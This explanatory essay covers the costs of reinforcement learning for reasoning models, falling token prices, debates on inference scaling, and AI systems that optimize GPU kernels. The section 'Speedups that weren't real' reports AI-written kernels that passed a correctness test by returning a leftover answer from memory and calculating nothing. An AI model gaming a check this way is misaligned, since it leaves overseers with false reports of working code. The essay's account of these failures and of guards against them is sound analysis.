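A pre-trained model usually learns to reason through reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers. It writes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each right attempt +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

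These attempts add up. An invented training run of 8,000 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, takes about 8.2 million attempts. At two illustrative prices per million generated tokens, the bills are:

| | $60 per million | $2 per million |
|---|---|---|
| One answer of 20,000 tokens | $1.20 | $0.04 |
| 8.2 million attempts of 10,000 tokens | $4.9 million | $164,000 |

A developer that trains its own model pays for chips instead of paying list prices, so its costs can be much lower. The attempts contain 82 billion tokens. Generating each token takes 2 FLOPs per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so the total is 0.7% of the compute for a pre-training run like DeepSeek-V3's.

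The share of chip time is higher because generation uses chips inefficiently. Zadouri and colleagues cite a measurement in which utilization fell to 7% during generation. If training runs at 40% utilization, the attempts take about twice as long to generate as to learn from, and the whole RL run takes about 1.6% as much chip time as pre-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, the RL run costs roughly $90,000.

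Time also limits training, since each step has to wait for the model to finish its attempts. At 4.8 milliseconds per token, the earlier figure for Llama 3 8B, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes 48 seconds, and 8,000 steps take at least 4.4 days. At 30 milliseconds per token, the minimum is about four weeks. More chips let the model write more attempts in parallel but do little to speed up a single one. Developers can start the next step before the slowest attempts finish, but the model then learns partly from attempts by a slightly older version of itself.

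### What written steps add to a transformer

There is a mathematical reason to expect long answers to help. Parallel training limits what a transformer can do in one pass, and writing out steps gets around that limit. In the cup problem described earlier, the model can write the new order after every swap, so each pass has to handle only one swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for different numbers of written steps. The table assumes, as most theorists do, that the standard complexity classes really differ:

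| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most, problems solvable with working memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do while reading the input once, including the cup problem |
| About n² | Also whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
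| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time |

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token the transformer writes records the symbol the machine wrote in one step, the direction it moved and its new state. The transformer reads the symbol at the machine's current place on the tape by using attention to look up the last step that wrote there.

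The lookup has to match positions exactly, but attention computes averages, so position 3 may appear as 3/10 at token 10 and as 3/20 at token 20. Merrill and Sabharwal put each fraction in a list with 1/10 or 1/20, respectively, and the negatives of both numbers, then scale the list to length 1. Both lists become the same multiple of (3, 1, −3, −1), so the transformer can recognize that they refer to the same position.

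The proof uses an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified normalization step. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result for transformers whose numbers have a fixed number of bits, as they do on real chips. With T written steps, such a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T simple logic gates can, as long as the length of the list of numbers representing each token grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Without written steps, it can solve only problems in a class even smaller than TC⁰.

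Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition, which a shallow model can do in parallel. The other three probably require many steps in a row: combining a series of reorderings, squaring a number repeatedly, and working out the output of a logic circuit. On these three, models that answered directly needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote out the steps succeeded with a few layers.

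These results support counting reasoning as a new capability in the function sense, because the written steps let the same parameters compute functions that they can't compute in one pass. But the results show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. They also don't depend on the price of a token, which determines how many steps a user can afford.

Ignoring constants, n² steps for a 1,000-token input require a million tokens, which cost $60 or $2 at the two prices above. With n³ steps, the cost is $60,000 or $2,000. A thirtyfold fall in price therefore lets a user with a fixed budget handle inputs about 5.5 times as long if the number of steps grows as n², and about 3 times as long if it grows as n³. Time is a separate limit, since a billion steps take 56 days at 4.8 milliseconds per token. Merrill and Sabharwal call running polynomially many passes of a large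 transformer "likely intractable in practice".

More steps help in theory, since a transformer with no limit on steps can simulate any Turing machine. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a review, also cites work on the minimum number of steps that particular problems require. For these problems, training cannot bring a given type of transformer below that minimum.

### How tokens became cheaper

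Batching, which lets hundreds of requests share each reading of the model's parameters, was probably the most important early saving. But long chains of reasoning leave room for fewer requests, because each one needs a larger KV cache. For example, eight 80-gigabyte GPUs have about 500 gigabytes left after loading the 70-billion-parameter model from the discussion of long contexts. With grouped-query attention, that is enough for about 1,500 texts of 1,000 tokens but only 76 of 20,000 tokens. Reasoning models use more tokens, so they may also cost more per token.

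AI agents make this worse. Wu and colleagues report that agents use about 100 times as many tokens per run as a chatbot, and up to 1,000 times as many in extreme cases. They also estimate that in Llama 3 70B, attention takes more arithmetic than the feed-forward networks after about 19,000 generated tokens.

Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the chip has to read a large model's parameters. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large one checks them all in a single pass, as it would process a training text. It keeps the draft up to the first rejected token and supplies the next token itself. If the draft has four tokens and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, the large model produces on average

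(1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4

tokens per pass. The acceptance rule can preserve the large model's probabilities exactly, so this is an exact optimization. It also shortens the wait for a single answer, which batching doesn't.

Distillation trains a small, cheap model on chains of reasoning that a large one generated. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes proposes that distillation explains most of the fall in inference costs at a given quality. If so, much of that fall could not have come before the first reasoning models, because distillation first required an expensive model that could generate good chains of reasoning.

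Long answers also benefit from attention that doesn't have to read every earlier token in full. Linear attention leaves out softmax, so that the weight of an earlier token is simply the product q · k of the new query and the old key. The weighted sum of the values can then be regrouped:

sum of (q · kⱼ) vⱼ = (sum of vⱼ kⱼᵀ) q

The sum in brackets on the right is a fixed-size matrix that the model updates after each token, so generating token 100,000 takes no more arithmetic than generating token 100. Like other recurrent designs, linear attention has trouble finding details in a long text. MiniMax-M1, an open reasoning model from 2025, uses linear attention in most of its layers and ordinary attention in the rest.

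DeepSeek's recent models use sparse attention instead. A small indexer gives the earlier tokens rough scores, and the main attention step reads only the highest-scoring ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 introduced this design in 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reads fewer tokens than its predecessor, runs the indexer in 4 bits and compresses the KV cache. At a million tokens, the cache is about 2% of the size of a common grouped-query design's.

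The saving in arithmetic is also large. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the FLOPs needed to generate a token rise by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, with full attention, they would rise about 19-fold. DeepSeek acknowledges that V4.1-Flash still performs clearly worse than the largest closed models, though this may be due more to its size than to its attention.

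Zadouri and colleagues write that since models began to spend more computation on their answers, "inference efficiency now drives progress in AI". That is a reasonable motive for designing more efficient attention, but it arose in response to reasoning models. DeepSeek's sparse attention came out at least a year after o1, so it can't have made the first reasoning models possible.

### Falling prices and rising bills

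Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how the price of running a benchmark changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by its price at the time, so a model that thinks for longer costs more even if its tokens are cheap. Among models that were the cheapest for their score when they came out, the price of a given score fell each year by these factors:

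| Benchmark | Yearly fall | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7 | 0.7–32 |

The programming data are so sparse that prices may not have fallen at all. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues divided the fall into three parts:

1.15 (competition) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.22 (algorithms) ≈ 5.3

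The estimate of the algorithmic part comes from open models, whose providers compete on price, with the improvement in hardware removed. "Algorithms" here includes better data and distillation. The estimate also depends on which models are included. With all open models, rather than only the cheapest for their score, the algorithmic factor was 0.85, which would mean a slight loss of efficiency.

Other estimates are much higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an earlier Epoch AI range of 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Those figures also include the effects of cheaper hardware, pricing decisions, and savings that developers get from extra training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says the earlier analysis doesn't account for reasoning models, and gives a very rough range of 5-fold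 to 10-fold instead.

In Epoch AI's example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to about fivefold per year. The entire saving came from using fewer tokens.

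Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. This cost can rise even as tokens get cheaper. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many tokens, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

Some of this progress therefore seems to have come more from higher spending than from better technology. Holding the price constant roughly halves the measured rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond, but has a smaller effect on the maths and programming benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL may have helped more on those tests without directly raising the cost of an answer.

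### Ord's doubts about inference scaling

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that reasoning models owe most of their gains to the extra tokens they use. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the older Claude model that he assumes it started from. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and read off what it would score at the older model's length. This separates the gain into two parts, in percentage points:

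| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longer chains had up to 30 times as many tokens. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier credited about half of the gain to RL, because the new model did better even with its reasoning turned off. Ord points out that even with reasoning off, the new model wrote about twice as much as the older one.

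Ord's figures don't show that cheap tokens alone would have produced most of the gain, because he says that RL taught the model to make productive use of the longer chains. The older model might have gained little from writing 30 times as much, so the second column depends on both the training and the tokens, and their effects can't be neatly separated.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* then compares how much scores improve with more inference compute and with more reinforcement learning (RL) compute. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on a maths test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. A tenfold increase in RL compute, as from o1 to o3, raises scores about as much as letting the model write three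 times as many tokens. More RL can therefore make inference more efficient, since o3 reached the same scores as o1 with about a third of the inference compute.

Ord expects scaling up RL to get too expensive. When RL is a tiny part of training, multiplying it by ten costs almost nothing. When it is as large as pre-training, multiplying it by ten makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's RL was already that large in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord thought developers might get another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before scaling up RL stopped being cheap. After that, most gains would have to come from longer answers, which cost money every time someone uses the model.

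Ord also worries that AI agents already cost nearly as much as human workers for some tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he used a chart from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long people need for them. He divided the cost of each task by that time. At their most economical task lengths, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 per hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Ord cautions that METR seems to have estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, and that these estimates may be several times too high.

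Epoch AI replies that the burden is temporary. If a task costs $50,000 when a model can first do it, and prices fall tenfold per year, it costs $500 two years later. Epoch AI accepts that small distilled models may be too brittle for this trend to continue at every level of ability. It also considers the evidence on RL limited, because OpenAI removed the absolute amounts of compute from its charts and, at smaller scales, one RL algorithm improved more than twice as fast with compute as another.

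Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that not every increase in cost is inference scaling. Suppose a model does a one-hour task for $10, and its successor does an eight-hour task for $80. The cost has risen eightfold, but both models cost a twelfth as much as Ord's $120-per-hour engineer. Redwood Research counts an increase as inference scaling only if the cost rises relative to that of human labour. It suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks at a similar cost relative to human labour, though it illustrates this with invented data. A commenter suggested testing directly whether inference costs double faster than the length of the tasks that models can complete. Ord's data partly test this, and his hourly costs did rise with task length, but he compared only a few models.

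It is also somewhat unclear how much of the early gain came from reasoning. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord notes that brute force can produce similar curves, such as when a model makes many separate attempts and someone picks out the right answer. He guesses that o1 did better than that, because otherwise its long development would be hard to explain.

### Whether low prices came first

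Some of the first results from reasoning models were expensive. Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 in its strongest setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. At $60 per million tokens, that would pay for 50 million tokens per puzzle. So a developer could show what the method could do without cheap answers, but customers needed them. The later fall in prices mostly brought the capability to more people, as the price view predicts.

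Cheap tokens were probably not necessary for training. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train, in total, than the models they started from. If generation and learning had both cost 30 times as much, RL would have added about 30%. A leading company could have paid that for a model that was much better at maths and programming. The 1% is a guess, because the real figures are secret, but it is fairly close to the 1.6% for the hypothetical run above.

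The price may have mattered more while researchers were still looking for the right method. Someone who isn't sure RL will work is unlikely to spend millions of dollars on each attempt. A hundred failed experiments, each a tenth the size of the run in the first table, would cost $49 million at the higher price and $1.6 million at the lower one. Cheap generation probably sped up the discovery, much as faster chips did for neural networks, though the companies involved haven't published how many experiments they ran.

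Reasoning models probably needed better pre-trained models more than they needed cheaper tokens. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will succeed. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, that chance is under 2%, and the developer needs nearly 1,700 attempts to reach 81%. Improving the model's success rate from 0.1% to 10% therefore saves about as much as making tokens 100 times cheaper. Efficiency innovations in pre-training may thus have done more than those in inference to make reasoning models possible.

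Since then, fast generation has become more important for training. Suppose generating the attempts takes two-thirds of the chip time used for RL, as in the example above, and becomes three times as fast. This saves about 0.4% of the chip time for the whole training run if RL takes 1% of it, as it did at first, and 22% if RL takes half, as it may have for Grok 4.

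## Whether optimizations found by AI could open new capabilities

People found nearly all the speedups described so far. Since 2025, AI systems have found some too, mostly by rewriting kernels, programs that each carry out a single operation, such as attention, on a GPU. Kernels suit automated search because a computer can quickly check whether a new version gives the right output and how fast it runs. A faster kernel usually just shortens a run that its developer could already afford. To open a new capability, the kernel would have to remove a limit on memory or response time, or save so much that no developer could match the result by spending more.

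### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of the same name that Google was already using internally. Two Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and a database stores the versions so that later changes can build on the good ones.

For one important kernel in Gemini, the system found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. The kernel became 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. Amdahl's law gives the kernel's share of the run. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19%, less time. If f is its share of the total training time, then

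f × 0.19 = 0.01

so f is about 5%. Even an infinitely fast version would have cut training time by only about 5%. Alexander Novikov, a researcher at the company, told VentureBeat that his team looks for critical pieces where a speedup has as much impact as possible, so most other kernels would probably save less.

A 1% saving shortens a two-month training run by about 14 hours. By the earlier formula for waiting, it makes a computation possible less than three days sooner if budgets grow 4.1-fold per year, and two weeks sooner if only hardware improves. Halving the training time would take 69 such savings. Each is worth a lot of money to Google, but it doesn't make it possible to train a model that was out of reach before.

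AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster, and the steps before and after it 15% faster. The University of Virginia's *Module*, a set of course notes on coding agents, explains that the system edited compiler-generated code in a format that people don't normally edit by hand. The speedups are measured against the compiler's version, so they don't show that AlphaEvolve beat the best hand-written attention program. The reported saving is in time rather than memory. By the earlier square-root rule, a 1.325-fold speedup lets a model process a text about 15% longer in the same attention time.

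One of AlphaEvolve's results has a gain that grows with scale, at least on paper. Multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers takes 64 multiplications with the ordinary method and 49 with one that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969. The system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, gives a method that takes 48. A program can treat a large table as a 4 × 4 table of blocks, divide each block in the same way and continue down to single numbers, so it saves another 2% at each level. Two tables with 16,384 rows and columns have seven levels, and

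(48/49)⁷ ≈ 0.87

so the new method takes about 13% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. But it uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes at least three ordinary multiplications. Language models use ordinary numbers, so the new method would need more multiplications than Strassen's for any table that fits in a computer. The 23% speedup for Gemini came from dividing up the work differently, not from this method.

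These figures come from Google. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out in a review that nobody outside Google could use or study AlphaEvolve yet. Google Cloud has since begun to offer it to businesses.

### Kernels that beat FlashAttention

In *AVO*, Nvidia used an AI agent to optimize attention for its Blackwell chips. Engineers had already spent months tuning FlashAttention-4 and cuDNN, Nvidia's kernel library, for these chips. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and could read chip manuals, FlashAttention-4's source code and its own earlier versions. In seven days without human help, it explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions.

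The final kernel was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN in the forward pass, on texts of 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. On the shorter texts, when every token could attend to every other, the differences were within measurement noise.

The largest single improvement concerned the running maximum, which FlashAttention uses to correct earlier results when a larger score appears. The agent's previous version checked each time whether a correction was needed. The new one always multiplies by a correction factor, which is 1 when nothing has changed. This takes slightly more arithmetic, but the chip's processors spend less time waiting for each other. Attention became 8.1% faster when later tokens were left visible and 1.6% faster when they were blanked out. FlashAttention also does extra arithmetic to reduce waiting, but unlike FlashAttention, this change saves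 no memory.

A faster attention kernel speeds up the whole model more when the text is longer. In the 70-billion-parameter model from the discussion of long contexts, attention accounts for about 4% of the arithmetic needed to read 4,096 tokens, 23% for 32,768 tokens and 91% for a million. If running time follows the same proportions, making attention 10.5% faster speeds up the whole model by less than half a percent at 4,096 tokens, about 2% at 32,768 and about 9% at a million.

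*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports similar gains for KernelSeek, an agent that started from slow but general kernels. Its attention kernels were on average 1.10 times as fast as the fastest alternative in each test on Hopper chips, and 1.07 times as fast on Blackwell. Its advantage was larger when compared only with open-source programs. The fastest alternative in 92 of the 124 Blackwell tests was cuDNN, which beat KernelSeek at some common jobs.

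People are also still finding gains of this size. The program by Stashuk and colleagues was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average, and 13.0% faster in the forward pass when attention didn't mask any tokens.

Nvidia also tried its agent on other kernels, and some of the gains were much larger:

| Operation | Compared with | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | cuDNN | Up to 1.035 |
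| Ordinary attention | FlashAttention-4 | Up to 1.105 |
| Triangle attention, used to predict protein structures | Nvidia's cuEquivariance | About 1.05 |
| 4-bit matrix multiplication in groups | OpenAI's Triton version | 1.10 on average |
| Sparse attention | MiniMax's version | 1.49 on average |
| 8-bit mixture-of-experts layer | FlashInfer-Bench | 1.60 on average |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design | Flash Linear Attention | Up to 4.1 |

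The biggest speedup was for a fairly new design, which engineers have probably had less time to tune than ordinary attention.

### How much room is left

The best attention kernels already run fairly close to their chips' peak speed. The fastest kernel in *AVO* performed 1,668 trillion FLOPs per second, which is 74% of the 2,250 trillion that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists as the chip's peak for 16-bit arithmetic. Another program that does the same arithmetic on the same chip can therefore be at most 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. *AutoKernel* (2026) reports that FlashAttention-3 reaches 85% of peak on the H100, which limits any further speedup to about 1.18 times. Attention programs had more room to improve a few years ago, when FlashAttention-2 reached 50 to 73% of peak on the A100.

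Whole training runs are less efficient than their best kernels because they also lose time to communication and smaller operations. A run at 40% utilization could be sped up at most 2.5-fold. If AI systems somehow achieved all of that speedup, a developer who follows the Chinchilla rule could train a model about 1.6 times as large in the same time. Budgets growing 4.1-fold per year would allow the same increase after eight months.

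AI systems that only tune existing programs are unlikely to produce a model that would otherwise be out of reach, but they could make a new model available a few months sooner. They may save even more engineering time than computing time. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimizing a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

### Anthropic's 52-fold speedup

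Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports a much larger speedup. Whenever the company releases a model, it gives that model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness tests. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

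All of these factors are relative to the starting code. If the 52-fold speedup came entirely from using the chip better, the original code must have used less than 2% of the chip's peak speed. Tuning could not produce the same speedup in a run that already uses 40%. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". It considers the comparisons between models and with the human researcher more informative.

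That comparison is good evidence that Claude got much better at optimizing code within a year, although Anthropic designed the test and reported the results. The improved code only trains a small model that the original code could already train. The new ability is Claude's skill at optimization, which Anthropic measured by the speedup.

### Speedups that weren't real

Some reported speedups have been mistakes. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced large speedups for kernels that its AI system had written, but some of the kernels had bypassed the test meant to check their output. This can happen if a test program runs the original kernel first and leaves the right answer in memory. A new kernel that returns the contents of that memory will then seem correct and extremely fast, even though it calculates nothing.

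Automated search makes such errors more likely because it tries many versions and keeps whichever scores best. Timing noise can also make a version look faster than it is. If 500 versions are equally fast, but each timing varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5%, the best of them will typically look about 1.5% faster than average, which is as large as some of the reported gains over cuDNN.

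Researchers have several ways to guard against this. *AutoKernel* puts each new version through five stages of correctness tests. *Ask, Don't Equip* times the competing programs one after another on the same GPU, with identical inputs. In *AVO*, a version with wrong output scores zero, and Nvidia ran each final timing ten times using the FlashAttention-4 developers' own timing program. But Nvidia took those timings in the same test settings that guided the search, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. Reassuringly, the agent needed only about 30 minutes to adapt its kernel to grouped-query attention, and the adapted version was still up to 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4.

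### Where faster programs could still matter

FlashAttention is the best reason to expect more from AI-written kernels than these percentages suggest. It only reordered known operations, yet its memory savings grow with the length of the text. An AI system searching for better attention programs in 2020 could in principle have found the same method, especially if it had scored programs on whether they could handle long texts.

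Today's systems start from code that already avoids storing the tables of attention scores. Most of the memory still used during inference holds the parameters and the KV cache, which an exact program has to store or recalculate. Response time has a similar limit. The 4.8 milliseconds per token calculated earlier for Llama 3 8B is the time an H100 takes to read the parameters once. Faster arithmetic therefore wouldn't shorten the wait for a single user. Speculative decoding gets more than one token from each reading, but it requires reorganizing the whole generation process. AI systems might find similar methods if developers let them change more than a single kernel.

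New chips also create room for improvement, as Blackwell did when it made softmax the bottleneck in attention. AI systems could adapt programs to a new chip faster than people can, though this work would partly serve only to keep utilization from falling.

AI systems can also help design chips, which raises the hardware limit. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's next generation of TPUs contains a circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much faster or more efficient the circuit makes the chip.

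Automated optimization may matter most for unusual model designs, which are the most likely to lose Hooker's hardware lottery. *CuBridge* (2026) uses a language model to adapt FlashAttention's code to kinds of attention that the standard library doesn't support, including one that replaces softmax with a different function. The 4.1-fold speedup for Gated DeltaNet could likewise make experiments with recurrent models faster. If researchers no longer have to wait for an expert to write a fast kernel, they can test more designs at a useful scale, and one of those might have abilities that current models lack. The new design would be the direct cause of those abilities, but the speedup would have helped researchers find them, much as GPUs helped researchers discover what neural networks could do.

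### Searches that change the model

AI systems can also search for new designs directly. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state. Starting from a simple attention-based probe, AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs. The researchers chose two of the best for further comparison, and both used an approach similar to MultiMax, another design in the paper.

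The search needed a lot of human help. The researchers typically ran a small search first and tested the probes it found on data the search hadn't used. They then worked out why the probes did worse on that data before starting a larger run. They also trained each design several times so that a lucky run would have less influence on the score.

Training a probe takes far less compute than training a language model, but a similar search for language model designs would be feasible if the test models were tiny. Training 2,500 models with 10¹⁷ FLOPs each would take one H100 about a week at 40% utilization. At 10²² FLOPs each, the total would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, slightly more than the usual estimate for GPT-4.

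Whether a search using small experiments would find anything important depends on how gains grow with scale. According to figures quoted by Forethought, the transformer was already about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 28 times at 10¹⁷, so a search that included the transformer would have detected its advantage. But in the small experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, multi-query and sparse attention never had an efficiency gain above 1×, so a search based on those results would have ruled out both.

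Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open research question about whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in compute. However, their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

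Forethought argues that important methods are easier to recognize in larger experiments. If so, AI researchers limited to small experiments might miss the methods that matter most, even if they try many ideas. Anthropic thinks that most progress comes from scaling models up and fixing what breaks, and that Claude can increasingly do this work. It cites the transformer and mixture-of-experts as examples of rare ideas that arrive years apart, and considers it an open question whether current methods can give an AI system the judgment to choose which problems to work on.

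Outside language models, AlphaEvolve has already made one model much more reliable. Google DeepMind had trained a neural network to plan the flow of power through an electricity grid, but it found a workable solution for only 14% of problems. With AlphaEvolve's help, that rose to over 88%. An exact optimization couldn't have done this, because it would have left the network's outputs unchanged. If a capability is a task that a model can do reliably, this is probably a new one for that network, though other methods could already solve such problems with more computation.

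The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve on one of its largest transformers, and Google DeepMind reports that training speed doubled and the model's quality improved. Because quality changed, AlphaEvolve must have done more than speed up a kernel. The announcement doesn't describe the changes, so it's unclear whether they would help larger models.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, attributed the faster pace of development and the better performance of the Gemini 4 models to progress in using AI systems to improve AI, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he didn't explain how the company does this, and that he gave much of the credit to investments and decisions from six or seven months earlier. Without those details, outsiders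 can't tell whether the AI systems found better methods or mostly helped engineers work faster.
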